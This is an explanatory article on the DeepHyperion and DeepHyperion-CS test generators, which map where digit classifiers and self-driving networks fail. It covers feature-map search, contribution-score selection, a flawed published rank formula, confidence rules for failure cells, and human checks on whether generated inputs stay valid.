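In this example of steps 5 to 7, the map's axes are turn count and maximum curvature, and the curvature axis runs from 0 to 0.1 per meter in 25 cells. The search picks a road with three turns whose sharpest bend has a radius of 25 meters. The maximum curvature is 1/25 = 0.04 per meter, which puts the road in cell (3, 10). The program moves one control point, which tightens the sharpest bend to a radius of 20 meters. The maximum curvature is now 0.05 per meter, so the mutant belongs in cell (3, 12). The car drives the new road with a fitness of 0.3.

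If cell (3, 12) is empty, the mutant fills it. If the cell holds a road with a fitness of 0.6, the mutant replaces that road. If the cell holds a road with a fitness of −0.1, the program discards the mutant. In all three cases, the parent stays in cell (3, 10).

The program can only move a road's control points and then measure which cell the new road belongs in, so it can't directly produce a road for a chosen cell, such as (3, 12). Mouret and Clune point out that if a program could step directly from cell to cell, it could work through them all and wouldn't need this kind of search.

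The random choice in step 5 keeps the search from concentrating on the worst failures, as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm might. It also lets progress in one cell help another. For example, the best road in a five-turn cell may descend from a two-turn road, through mutants that were kept in cells between them. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches that each targeted one cell.

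### How the map grows

During the search, the map is the smallest rectangle that contains every filled cell. The first input might go into cell (2, 3), which is then the whole map. If the next goes into (5, 1), the map grows to cover columns 2 to 5 and rows 1 to 3. It now has 4 × 3 = 12 cells, two of them filled. The other ten are included only because the map is a rectangle, and the search may never have tried to reach them. Negative values of a feature such as rotation give negative cell numbers.

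To put maps from different runs on a common grid, Zohdinasab and colleagues use this formula:

x′ = ⌊GS · (f − min) / (max − min)⌋

Here f is the feature value, GS is the number of cells along the axis, and min and max are the smallest and largest values across all runs of all tools. In the published digit maps, the boldness axis runs from 0 to 207 light pixels. With 25 cells, a digit with 100 light pixels goes into cell ⌊25 × 100/207⌋ = 12. The formula puts the largest value in cell 25, but if numbering starts at 0, the last cell is 24, so a program has to move that value back by one.

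The final count of failures therefore depends partly on the other tools in the comparison. If one of them produced just one digit with 414 light pixels, every cell on the boldness axis would become twice as wide. Two failures from neighboring cells could then end up in the same cell, lowering the count even though the search had produced the same digits.

### Choosing parents by their record

Random selection treats all filled cells alike, although some are much better starting points than others. The mutants of one road may keep landing in cells that already hold bad failures, while another road lies next to a region that the search hasn't reached. DeepHyperion-CS gives each input in the map a contribution score, the "CS" in its name:

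CS(x) = (number of mutants of x that won a place in the map) / (number of times the search selected x)

A mutant enters the map if it fills an empty cell or replaces an input whose fitness is higher than its own. Inputs that the search has never selected have a score of 1, which favors them.

Suppose the search selects a road and its mutant is added to the map. The road's score is 1/1 = 1. If the search selects the road again and the new mutant fails to replace the road already in its cell, the score drops to 1/2 = 0.5. A success on the third try would raise it to 2/3, and another failure would lower it to 1/3. If the first mutant had failed, the score would have dropped from 1 to 0. The paper mentions this case, although it also states that the score always stays above 0.

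The cap on fitness probably helps here. A mutant that only makes a known failure slightly worse loses under the cap, which lowers its parent's score. Without the cap, such mutants could keep raising that score.

Scores also become more reliable with repeated selection, but driving runs allow little of it. After the 80 seeds, a run has room for only about 220 mutants. In the first paper, Zohdinasab and colleagues reported an average of 111.8 filled cells for one pair of driving features. On a map of that size, the search would select each road only about twice, so most scores would reflect one or two attempts. A digit search runs thousands of tests, so its scores are based on much more data.

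In half of the iterations, on average, DeepHyperion-CS still picks a cell at random. In the other half it sorts the inputs by score and picks one according to its position in the list, so the score affects the chance of selection only through rank. The paper on DeepHyperion-CS states that a drop from 1.0 to 0.5 halves an input's chance of selection, but this doesn't follow from selection by rank. If every other input scored below 0.5, the input would stay at the top of the list and its chance wouldn't change.

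### An error in the published selection formula

For the selection by rank, Zohdinasab and colleagues cite a method that Darrell Whitley, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, published in 1989 as part of an algorithm called Genitor. The formula in their paper differs from his. Whitley's own code from 1990 survives in the database program PostgreSQL, which uses it in a genetic algorithm that plans queries. In PostgreSQL's *geqo_selection.c*, the position in the list is

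index = N · (b − √(b² − 4(b − 1)r)) / (2(b − 1))

where N is the length of the list, b is the bias and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula in the DeepHyperion-CS paper lacks the "b −" in front of the root.

With the published bias of 1.5, Whitley's formula gives 0 for r = 0 and N for r = 1, so it covers the whole list. Without the "b −", it gives 1.5N for r = 0 and 0.5N for r = 1, so it never reaches the first half of the list and points past the end whenever r is below 0.625.

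The sort order is a separate problem. A comment in the code gives the probability distribution behind Whitley's formula as f(x) = b − 2(b − 1)x, where x runs from 0 at the start of the list to 1 at the end. For a bias of 1.5, f(x) is 1.5 − x, which makes the first item three times as likely as the last, so the best candidates have to come first. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb likewise describe ranking as sorting the population from best to worst and giving no item more copies than the one above it.

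The DeepHyperion-CS paper instead sorts the inputs in ascending order of contribution score. With Whitley's correct formula, this order would favor the inputs that had contributed least, the opposite of the intended effect. With the formula as printed, and a new draw whenever the index falls outside the list, it would favor high scores but never use the lower half of the list in these iterations. Neither combination matches the description in the text. Using Whitley's formula with a descending sort would fix this in a reimplementation, and the released code is worth checking to see which version produced the published results.

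The paper also wrongly states that bias values near 1.0 favor low-ranked inputs. Setting b = 1 in the distribution gives f(x) = 1, so all positions are equally likely. The documentation for xegaSelectGene's *SelectLRSelective* (2025), a software implementation of Whitley's method, also describes a bias of 1.0 as uniform random selection. It recommends values above 1 and preferably below 2, with 1.5 as the default.

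Even in its correct form, the method exerts only gentle selection pressure. Half of the selections are random and the other half follow 1.5 − x, so the overall distribution is 1.25 − 0.5x. The input with the highest score is only 1.67 times as likely to become a parent as the one with the lowest. Goldberg and Deb warn that Genitor's strong pressure can make a population converge too early. A feature map has some protection against this because each cell holds one input, and a mutant can displace only the input in its own cell.

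### What the contribution score gained

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion-CS with plain DeepHyperion on six pairs of features. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one tool's runs tend to rank above the other's. In the table, "more" and "faster" mark a statistically significant advantage for DeepHyperion-CS, with the paper's rating of the effect size in parentheses.

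| Feature pair | Mapped misbehaviors | Filled cells | Speed of finding misbehaviors | Speed of filling cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity, boldness | more (large) | more (small) | faster | faster |
| Rotation, boldness | more (large) | more (large) | faster | faster |
| Rotation, discontinuity | more (large) | more (large) | faster | faster |
| Mean lateral position, steering variation | more (medium) | no clear difference | faster | no clear difference |
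| Mean lateral position, turn count | more (large) | no clear difference | faster | faster |
| Steering variation, maximum curvature | no clear difference | more (medium) | no clear difference | no clear difference |

DeepHyperion-CS thus found more mapped misbehaviors for five of the six pairs and filled more cells for four. It never did significantly worse.

The gain was largest on the map of rotation and discontinuity, where DeepHyperion-CS found over 120 more mapped misbehaviors than DeepHyperion and filled almost twice as many cells. Much of this gain came from orientation values below −60. DeepHyperion had missed large areas in that range on both maps with a rotation axis, and DeepHyperion-CS found many failures there. The two tools produced similar maps for discontinuity and boldness.

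The additional failures on the rotation maps were also farther apart. To measure this, Zohdinasab and colleagues averaged the distance from each failing cell to the failing cell farthest from it. If the failing cells are (2, 3), (5, 1) and (5, 2), these distances are 5, 5 and 4, and the average is 4.67. DeepHyperion-CS scored higher than DeepHyperion on both rotation maps and on the map of mean lateral position and turn count. The difference was not significant on the other three maps.

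On the driving maps, the two pairs with more mapped misbehaviors had no significant increase in filled cells, and the one pair with more filled cells had no significant increase in misbehaviors. Zohdinasab and colleagues had expected that exploring more feature combinations might expose more failures. The digit results fit this idea, but the extra failures on the driving maps seem to have come mostly from finding worse roads while filling about the same number of cells.

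Zohdinasab and colleagues measured efficiency as the area under a curve of mapped misbehaviors against time, which is larger when misbehaviors are found earlier. Suppose two searches each map 200 misbehaviors in an hour. One finds them at a steady pace over the whole hour, and the other finds them all at a steady pace in the first ten minutes. The areas are 6,000 and 11,000, so the second search counts as 83% more efficient although the final maps are equally full. The paper's headline figure of 65% means that DeepHyperion-CS's area was 65% larger than the next-best tool's for rotation and discontinuity, not that it needed 65% less time. This is the largest advantage the paper reports. DeepHyperion-CS pulled clearly ahead of DeepHyperion after eight minutes for those features, and after three minutes for rotation and boldness.

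The driving results are weaker evidence for the score than the digit results, partly because of how the researchers decided when to stop. The digit experiments had a fixed 30 runs. In the driving experiments, the researchers ran each feature pair at least ten times, then stopped once the difference between the two versions was statistically significant, once they had enough data to expect to detect a real difference, or after 20 runs. Checking for significance repeatedly and stopping when it appears produces more false positives than the nominal 5%.

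In the driving comparison, some of the difference between DeepHyperion and DeepHyperion-CS could also come from DeepHyperion-CS starting with more seed roads and a larger population, rather than from the score. Zohdinasab and colleagues write that they ran the other tools, including DeepHyperion, with the settings that had performed best in their original papers. For DeepHyperion, this would mean 40 seed roads and an initial population of 24, against 80 and 48 for DeepHyperion-CS. The numbers of seeds for digits are the same in both papers.

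Only the side-by-side runs in the second paper show how much the new version improved on plain DeepHyperion, because the counts in the two papers aren't comparable. For mean lateral position and steering variation, the first paper reports an average of 53.4 mapped misbehaviors for plain DeepHyperion. In the second paper, the chart of driving results ends at about 35 for both versions and all feature pairs. The driving network was retrained on different roads between the two papers. The second paper's comparison also included another tool, which can change the range of the map's axes and therefore the size of its cells.

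The driving experiments take much longer than the digit experiments. For one tool and one pair of features, 10 runs of ten hours each take 100 hours of simulated driving, and 20 runs take 200. Thirty digit runs take 30 hours.

The digit search was still filling new cells at the end of its hour, though more slowly than at the start, and Zohdinasab and colleagues conclude that it had not reached saturation. Some of the empty cells on the published digit maps therefore probably represent kinds of handwriting that a longer search would have found.

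## Reading the finished map

A finished search can produce two kinds of map. A worst-input map shows the input with the lowest fitness in each cell, like the four-by-four map of fives. A misbehavior probability map shows what share of all the inputs generated in each cell made the system fail. The two maps can look very different for the same search because a single failure is enough to mark a cell on a worst-input map.

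If a search generates 40 images that belong in one cell and the classifier gets 10 of them wrong, the worst-input map shows one of those 10 with a circle around it, just as it would if all 40 had failed. The probability map gives the cell a value of 10/40 = 0.25. To draw this map, the program must record every input it tried, including those it discarded. Darker shading means a higher probability, and a blank cell means no run generated an input there.

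Roads with sharp bends show how a worst-input map differs from a probability map. In the small worst-input map in the DeepHyperion-CS paper, the car failed on sharp curves regardless of the number of turns. The 2021 DeepHyperion paper mapped failure probability over nearly the same two features, turn count and minimum radius, and found no region where failure was very likely. The two papers tested different driving networks, but both results could be true of one car. For each number of turns, the search may find a sharply bending road on which the car fails, even if the car drives many other roads in the same cell without failing.

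Zohdinasab and colleagues calculate the share of failures in each run separately, then average those shares across runs. If one run generates a single image in a cell and it fails, and another generates 40 of which 10 fail, the average is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, even though only 11 of the 41 images (27%) failed. The papers also don't specify how they treat runs that never reached the cell. If three of ten runs reached it and everything they generated there failed, the average is 1 when the other seven runs are excluded and 0.3 when they count as zero.

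### The rule for a high-confidence cell

A cell with one input has a misbehavior probability of either 0 or 1. On the maps of photographs in Zohdinasab's thesis, about 40% of the cells held a single input. The DeepHyperion papers therefore draw a thick border around a cell only if its misbehavior probability is above 0.8 and the lower end of the Wilson confidence interval for that probability is above 0.65.

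The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a true proportion, given a limited number of trials. Its lower end is

(p + z²/2n − z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of inputs that failed, n is the number of inputs, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). The simpler textbook interval, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), has no width at all when every input fails, so it would treat two failures in two tries as certainty. Wilson's lower bound for two in two is only 0.34.

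At 95% confidence, the rule works out as follows:

| Failures | Share | Wilson lower bound | High-confidence cell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 0.646 | no |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.676 | yes |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.596 | no |
| 12 of 13 | 0.92 | 0.667 | yes |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.699 | yes |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.711 | no |

The last row fails because its share is not above 0.8. For small samples, the lower bound is the harder condition to meet. A cell needs at least eight inputs to meet it, or 13 if one result is correct.

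The papers don't state their confidence level. At 90%, six failures in six would be enough, and at 99% it would take 13 in 13. They also don't explain which n the formula uses when the probability is averaged over several runs. This matters most for driving, where filled cells on the 2021 map of mean lateral position and steering variation averaged fewer than three drives per run, so few could reach eight drives without combining runs.

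Some cells will also get a thick border by luck. If a cell has eight inputs and a true failure probability of 0.65, all eight will fail about 3% of the time. Among 300 such cells, about ten would get a thick border. A block of neighboring high-confidence cells is therefore better evidence than an isolated cell.

### Which fives the classifier got wrong

Each of the three digit maps in the 2021 paper had several regions with a high misbehavior probability. On the map of rotation and boldness, the classifier was very likely to misclassify thin fives that leaned to the left. On the map of discontinuity and boldness, it often misclassified digits with thin, broken strokes and, as in the four-by-four example, bold fives whose strokes closed into a loop. The DeepHyperion-CS paper also reports that thick, unbroken digits are likely to be misclassified.

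Some of the axes behind these descriptions are more reliable than others. The discontinuity metric matched people's ratings closely, so "broken" is a fairly safe description. The boldness metric matched them less closely, and a low value can mean a faint stroke as well as a thin one.

"Left-leaning" is the least certain, because the rotation metric matched the ratings worst of the three. The published rotation axis also runs from −181 to 182, which can't be degrees of tilt, since a line can lean at most 90 degrees from the vertical. A developer who reads that failures lie below −60 should look at the images in those cells before collecting handwriting with a 60-degree slant.

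None of the axes measures loops. Zohdinasab and colleagues arrived at that explanation by looking at the images in the bold cells, where fives with and without a loop can sit together if they have similar numbers of light pixels. A tester could check the explanation by adding a feature that counts the enclosed areas in a digit. An ordinary five has none, while a six or a nine has one. If loops cause the failures, bold fives without an enclosed area should mostly pass. (Whether a five with a closed loop is still a five is a separate question.)

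The patterns did not depend much on how the search chose which inputs to mutate. For discontinuity and boldness, the DeepHyperion-CS map had only two more high-confidence cells than the DeepHyperion map, and the two tools' driving maps showed almost the same patterns. This is reassuring, although both tools mutate inputs the same way and tested the same networks.

### Where the car failed

Two of the three probability maps for driving in the 2021 paper have a clear region of likely failure. On the map of mean lateral position and steering variation, the car tended to fail when it drove close to the edge of its lane and its steering varied a lot. On the map of mean lateral position and minimum radius, it tended to fail when it drove close to the edge of its lane on a road with at least one very sharp turn.

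The third map, which plotted turn count against minimum radius, had no region of high failure probability. It was the only one of the three that used only structural features, and Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioral features may be more useful for characterizing the conditions that trigger failures.

The difference between these three maps may come from mean lateral position, which is closely related to the definition of failure, rather than from an advantage of behavioral features in general. Only the two maps with a clear region used that feature. A map of turn count and steering variation would help separate the two explanations, because it has a behavioral axis but not mean lateral position. The researchers also ran the search with that pair and found about 140 failures per run, but they did not include its probability map. The DeepHyperion-CS paper shows a map of steering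 variation and maximum curvature but does not describe where the failures lie on it.

The structural map may also have lacked the right axes. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues found that failing roads typically have a sharp bend after a long straight, a pattern that turn count and minimum radius don't capture. If the car fails on such roads but passes others with the same number of turns and the same sharpest bend, their shared cell gets a middling probability, even though the road's shape determined the result. The absence of a dark region shows that these two features don't isolate the failures, but other structural features might.

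### How much of the driving pattern is built in

Mean lateral position probably measures the average distance left before the car reaches the limit, which would explain the contradictory descriptions of it. In the DeepHyperion-CS paper, its axis runs from 145 to 199 and has no unit. If the lane is 4 meters wide, half its width is 200 centimeters, so the best drive would have been 1 centimeter off center on average and the worst 55 centimeters. If the values were instead centimeters from the lane center, the car would have averaged about a meter and a half off center even on its best drive, which seems unlikely given how many roads it handled without trouble.

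On this reading, low values mean driving near the edge. This matches how Zohdinasab and colleagues discuss their results, but not their formal definition. The released code would show which meaning they used.

Under this reading, the axis would also overlap directly with failure. The fitness is the smallest remaining distance during the drive, and the position on the axis would be the average remaining distance, so failures would tend to gather at the low end for almost any car.

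The overlap is not complete, however. Suppose a program records 20 moments of a drive in a 4-meter lane. One car is 20 centimeters off center at 19 of them and 210 centimeters off at the other. It fails, although its average remaining distance is 170.5 centimeters. Another car stays 50 centimeters off center throughout and passes, although its average remaining distance is only 150 centimeters. All the values on the published axis are positive, so under this reading no cell contains failures purely by definition.

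The same paper reports that drives with similar steering variation could pass or fail depending on mean lateral position. This is unsurprising given the overlap, and it explains little about why the car drifted.

Steering variation has a different problem, since it may be a result of the failure. The program computes it over the whole drive, so swerving back after leaving the lane raises the value. A tester could instead measure steering only until the car first crosses the limit. If failing drives still showed more variation, the erratic steering would have come before the failure.

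Both features also come from research on grading drivers. Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, collected 126 measures of driving quality from studies of human drivers. They had 63 people rate videos of simulated self-driving, and built automatic pass-or-fail checks from the 26 measures that best matched the ratings. A measure designed to detect bad driving will separate bad drives from good ones, so it is useful for sorting failures by type but does little to explain them.

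A competition for road generators has used these features to sort failures. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) placed lane departures on a four-dimensional map of direction coverage, maximum curvature, steering variation and mean lateral position, with ten intervals per feature. The *SBFT 2024 CPS Tool Competition Report* (2024) kept these axes and added a measure of diversity based on clustering. The overlap does less harm in the competition because the map contains only failures and the organizers use it to judge how varied those failures are.

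### Why the probabilities are not failure rates

The inputs behind a probability map come from a search for failures, so they are far from typical. A digit classifier of the same design misclassified 11 of the 892 fives in the MNIST test set (1.2%). In one hour, the 2021 search generated an average of 7,292 misclassified fives while filling the map of rotation and boldness. For the driving map of mean lateral position and steering variation, it found an average of 183 failing drives per run. If a run has about 300 drives, the car failed on roughly 60% of them, but that figure does not estimate its failure rate on randomly generated roads.

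The excess arises because the search creates new roads by mutating ones that already failed. Suppose the car would fail on one in 20 randomly generated roads in a cell. Once the search finds a failing road there, moving one of its control points slightly often produces another road in the same cell with the same fault. Of 20 such mutants, 18 may fail, and the cell gets a thick border even though most roads with those features are harmless.

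This bias can also differ between cells, so even ranking the cells is risky. The digit search starts from 800 real fives, nearly all of which the classifier gets right. If the program counts them, they lower the probability in cells for ordinary handwriting. Cells for unusual handwriting contain few or no real fives, so their probabilities depend almost entirely on mutants. This difference could explain part of the contrast between pale and dark regions.

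The mutants are also related to one another, while the Wilson interval assumes independent trials. A standard correction from survey statistics treats n inputs in groups of m as equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 20 inputs in a cell descend from four roads, with five mutants each, and ρ is 0.8. They are then equivalent to 20/4.2, or about 4.8, independent tests. If 18 of the 20 inputs fail, the correction lowers the Wilson lower bound from 0.70 to about 0.45, well below the threshold.

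Combining runs helps because each new run produces its own lines of descent. For digits, it helps less than one would expect from 30 runs. The seed pool is about as large as the number of fives in the test set, so nearly every run starts from the same images. Neighboring cells can also share ancestors, so even a block of high-confidence cells may descend from a few unusual fives.

A tester who needs a failure rate for a particular cell can draw a fresh sample. For a structural map, a program can generate random roads, compute their features without running the simulator, and keep the first 20 that belong in the cell. Driving them would take about 40 minutes. The share of these roads on which the car fails estimates the failure rate for that generator's roads in that cell, and the Wilson interval is then appropriate. Sampling takes much longer for a map with a behavioral axis, because the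 car has to drive each road before anyone knows which cell it belongs in.

### What a blank cell can mean

In ten one-hour runs that Zohdinasab reports, DeepHyperion-CS left more than half of the cells blank, on average, on each of the three digit maps. It filled an average of 269 to 289 of the 625 cells, depending on the map.

A map cell may be blank because it is impossible to fill or because the search did not reach it. The area below −60 on the rotation axis was largely blank on plain DeepHyperion's maps, yet DeepHyperion-CS found many failures there with the same one-hour budget. The blank area on the earlier maps therefore did not mean that no such digits existed or that the classifier handled them.

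A cell can also stay empty because of the limit on how far a mutated digit may differ from its seed. A wider collection of seeds might fill such a cell, but a longer search would not.

Whether a cell is blank depends on where the inputs come from. On the map of discontinuity and boldness, the fives in the MNIST test set fill 93 cells, while DeepHyperion-CS fills an average of 269. Small changes to real digits can therefore reach at least 176 cells that are blank on a map of the test images.

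A pale cell also differs from a blank one because it contains inputs that the search generated. Few or none of them failed, even though the search was designed to cause failures. This is some evidence that the system handles such inputs, and the evidence is stronger the more inputs the cell contains. Shading doesn't show that number, so a probability map is easier to interpret with the count printed in each cell.

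### Feature maps compared with heat maps

Heat maps, a common way to explain a network's mistake, color the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) compares feature maps with two heat-map methods, Integrated Gradients and LIME. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank input, such as a black image, moves toward the real one in small steps, and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the output along the way. LIME alters regions of the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output.

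The study examined 250 misclassified handwritten fives and 250 misclassified film reviews. Only 11 of the fives came from the MNIST test set, and two test generators supplied the other 239. The reviews were positive, but a network had labeled them negative. The features for the reviews were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs.

Part of the study examined whether the methods group inputs the same way. Each feature-map cell was a group, and a clustering algorithm grouped inputs with similar heat maps. The researchers measured similarity as 1 minus the average Gini impurity, which is the chance that two random draws from a group made by one method belong to different groups under the other. They calculated this score in both directions and kept the higher value. A score of 1 means that each group made by one method lies entirely inside a group made by the other.

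The average similarity was 0.65 between feature maps and Integrated Gradients and 0.64 between feature maps and LIME. Zohdinasab and colleagues consider these values relatively low and conclude that the methods provide different information. The study doesn't report what random groups would score, so individual scores are hard to interpret. The highest score, 0.94, was for a map with rotation as its only axis. But if 90% of the fives fell into one rotation cell, even large random groups would score about 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²), so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that two methods agree about the cause of a mistake.

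In the other part, software engineering researchers judged the explanations. Each questionnaire showed ten misclassified inputs, each with its feature values and both heat maps. Participants marked every explanation that seemed a plausible reason for the mistake, or none. The study collected 29 questionnaires on digits and 19 on reviews, which gives 290 and 190 judgments.

| Explanation marked as plausible | Digits | Film reviews |
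|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 71 (24%) | 74 (39%) |
| Integrated Gradients | 87 (30%) | 125 (66%) |
| LIME | 64 (22%) | 60 (32%) |
| None | 108 (37%) | 25 (13%) |

Across both tasks, participants rejected all three explanations in 28% of cases. For digits, "none" was the most common answer, and at most 13 of the 29 participants chose the feature map for any one image. Integrated Gradients did better than feature maps on both tasks, though only slightly on digits.

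The methods seemed to help with different mistakes. On the digits, participants chose only the feature map 36 times, only Integrated Gradients 58 times, and both 24 times. The largest gap was for a 5 that looked like a 9, where 23 participants chose Integrated Gradients and five chose the feature map. The Integrated Gradients heat map highlighted the pixels that closed the upper part of the 5 into a circle. Boldness, discontinuity and rotation can't describe a loop in a particular place, which is also why the digit maps need their example images.

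The study measured whether explanations seemed plausible to people, not whether they were correct or helped anyone predict or fix the next failure. Participants saw the feature values of one image at a time, without the surrounding map, so they could not compare a cell with its neighbors or see how often similar inputs failed. Neither task involved driving, where a single test produces thousands of camera images and each heat map explains only one.

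## Checking that the mapped failures are real

A 5 whose upper part closes into a circle can look like a 9, and if people would call it a 9, a classifier that does the same has made no mistake. The map still records a misbehavior because the program compares the classifier's output with the original label, 5. In driving tests, the car may leave its lane because of how one simulator models tires or draws the road, even if the network would steer well outside that simulator.

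### When a five stops being a five

Every mutant of a five keeps the label "5", so a mutant that has become a clear six gets a very low fitness, as does a clear five that the network misreads. The search may even favor the six, because an accurate network is usually more confident about a clear six than about a distorted five. DeepHyperion-CS reduces this problem by capping fitness, so a more extreme image can't replace a failure that has already reached −0.1.

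The problem is most serious for bold fives with a closed loop. If people still see a five, the network relies too much on loops, and adding more bold fives to the training data may help. If people see a six, the network's answer was correct, and training it on that image with the label "5" would teach it the wrong label.

DeepHyperion-CS limits the distance between a mutant and its seed, but this can't guarantee that the mutant keeps the seed's label. Turning three black pixels white stays within the limit, yet it may close a narrow gap in a five and make it look like another digit. Thickening the whole stroke can exceed the limit, even though people would still read the same digit.

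### How often people still see the original digit

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examines how often generated images are invalid. The study ran five test generators on three classifiers, which recognized MNIST digits, house numbers cropped from street photographs (the SVHN dataset) and ImageNet photographs. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each of the two digit tasks, all with the label "5". Four of the generators also produced 20 misclassified images of pizza for ImageNet.

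Then 220 people on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk classified the images, with two people seeing each image. For the digit tasks, they could pick one of the ten digits or answer that the image didn't show a digit. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task, even if it looks unnatural. A five that has turned into a good nine is therefore valid, but its original label is no longer correct.

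In the table, "valid" is the share of images that people recognized as belonging to the task, and "label kept" is the share of valid images that still showed a five or a pizza. Both exclude images on which the two people disagreed.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (alters pixels) | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
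| DLFuzz (alters pixels) | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad (generative network) | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations (generative network) | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus (moves outline points) | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | not run | not run |

On MNIST, people judged 96% of the images valid on average, but the two generative networks often changed the digit. Only 58% of Sinvad's valid images were still fives. On house numbers, 90% of Sinvad's images were valid, but only 9% of those kept their label. A tester who counted all of those valid images as failures would mostly be counting digits that were no longer fives.

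The study included DeepJanus but not DeepHyperion. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that both use the same input representation. The two assessors agreed about the validity of 96 of DeepJanus's 100 MNIST images. All 96 were valid and 93% were still fives, so about seven were not. If DeepHyperion's share is similar, most of its mapped misbehaviors are real. However, the images that are no longer fives probably aren't spread evenly over the map. They could fill most of a small region, such as the cells for bold fives with loops, and a developer would see a false pattern there.

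DeepHyperion's share of invalid images could also be higher than DeepJanus's because DeepJanus looks for images close to the point where the classifier changes its answer, while DeepHyperion also tries to fill cells for very unusual handwriting. Riccio and Tonella also cite their earlier study, which found that failing images were more likely to be invalid when the tested network was good. A good network classifies most clear fives correctly, so invalid images make up more of its remaining failures.

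The outline method did much worse on house numbers, where DeepJanus turned color photographs into black-and-white contours. The method's good result on MNIST depends on that dataset's simple images, which all have a single bright digit on a black background.

### Why software can't yet replace the assessors

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on the classifier's training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validator marks an image as invalid if the reconstruction is too poor.

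On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images, and their verdicts matched people's in 78% of cases. But they also made serious errors. Both validators accepted all 19 of the MNIST images that people rejected. DAIV also rejected 59 of DLFuzz's digits that people could read, because DLFuzz adds faint noise, whereas MNIST backgrounds are completely black. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including six that people rejected.

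An autoencoder measures how much an image resembles the training data, so it is a poor filter for a feature map. The search is supposed to find handwriting that is rare in that data, and a validator may reject a legible digit because it is rare. Neither validator checks the label, so a five that the search has changed into a normal-looking six would pass.

The more recent *TestifAI* (2026), which presents a tool for testing networks under combinations of image distortions, has the same difficulty. The tool uses the Kernel Inception Distance, a statistical measure of how far images are from ordinary ones, but images with the same score can be recognizable or unrecognizable. It therefore keeps severe cases and reports a validity estimate beside its robustness estimate, so that users can judge for themselves. A feature map could similarly show, in each failing cell, the share of people who still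 assign the original label.

Some generators can reduce the number of bad images at the source. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied generative networks that turn a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. They moved each code toward the average code:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the original code, w̄ is the average and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 0.6, the new code is 60% as far from the average as the original, and the image usually looks more typical.

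On MNIST, people judged 11 of 25 test images valid (44%) without this step and 20 of 25 (80%) with it at ψ = 0.6. The share was 64% at ψ = 0.8, 56% at 0.7 and 68% at 0.5, so it did not rise steadily, but with 25 images per setting a few judgments make a large difference. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the share of valid images rose from 52% without the step to 68% at ψ = 0.6. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, it was already 92% without the step, which left little room for improvement.

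The valid MNIST images also became less varied at ψ = 0.6, with the average visual difference between them falling from 0.194 to 0.152. Pulling images toward the average is likely to leave the map's outer cells empty, although an illumination search is meant to reach them.

Human judgment remains the standard in this work, and results depend on how researchers collect it. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which their assessors disagreed, which were probably the most ambiguous ones. For house numbers, this removed between 24% and 32% of each generator's output. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) instead lets people answer "unsure" and reports the share of such answers as a separate ambiguity score.

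Many test generators still assume that small changes preserve the label. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella state this assumption explicitly for DeepTheia, their successor to DeepHyperion-CS, in *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*. A tester can check a finished digit map directly by showing its failing images to people, who should not know the intended labels. There are at most a few hundred of these images because the map keeps only one per cell.

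### Roads and traffic that give the car a fair chance

Roads can also be unfair tests. Unless bend sharpness is limited, DeepHyperion may produce a bend that no car could follow at the test speed. A tester can check for this by having the simulator's autopilot drive every failing road on the map. If the autopilot leaves the lane at the same bend, the failure is weak evidence against the network.

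In traffic, another driver can make a crash unavoidable. *Dynasto* trains a second car to cause collisions and counts a collision only if that car behaved plausibly. Its rules, based on the highway scenarios in the ISO 34502 standard, exclude collisions where the second car cuts in or brakes too close to the tested car, or speeds up and hits it from behind.

For two cars in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

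d = (v_f² − v_l²) / 2a + v_f · τ + 5

where v_f is the speed of the car behind, v_l is the speed of the car in front, a is the braking rate of both cars (5 m/s²) and τ is the reaction time (0.2 seconds). If the tested car is driving at 30 meters per second and another cuts in at 25, the gap has to be 27.5 + 6 + 5 = 38.5 meters. A collision after a cut-in at 30 meters doesn't count, while one after a cut-in at 45 meters does.

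Such a rule is easy to apply to thousands of tests, but the number of valid failures depends on its constants. With a reaction time of one second, closer to that of a human driver, the safe gap would be 62.5 meters, and the collision after the cut-in at 45 meters would no longer count. Using its own constants, Dynasto found 60% to 70% more valid failures than its trained adversary alone, on two driving programs in a simple two-dimensional highway simulator. It found the extra failures by replaying the adversary's maneuvers with different starting positions, lanes and speeds for the cars.

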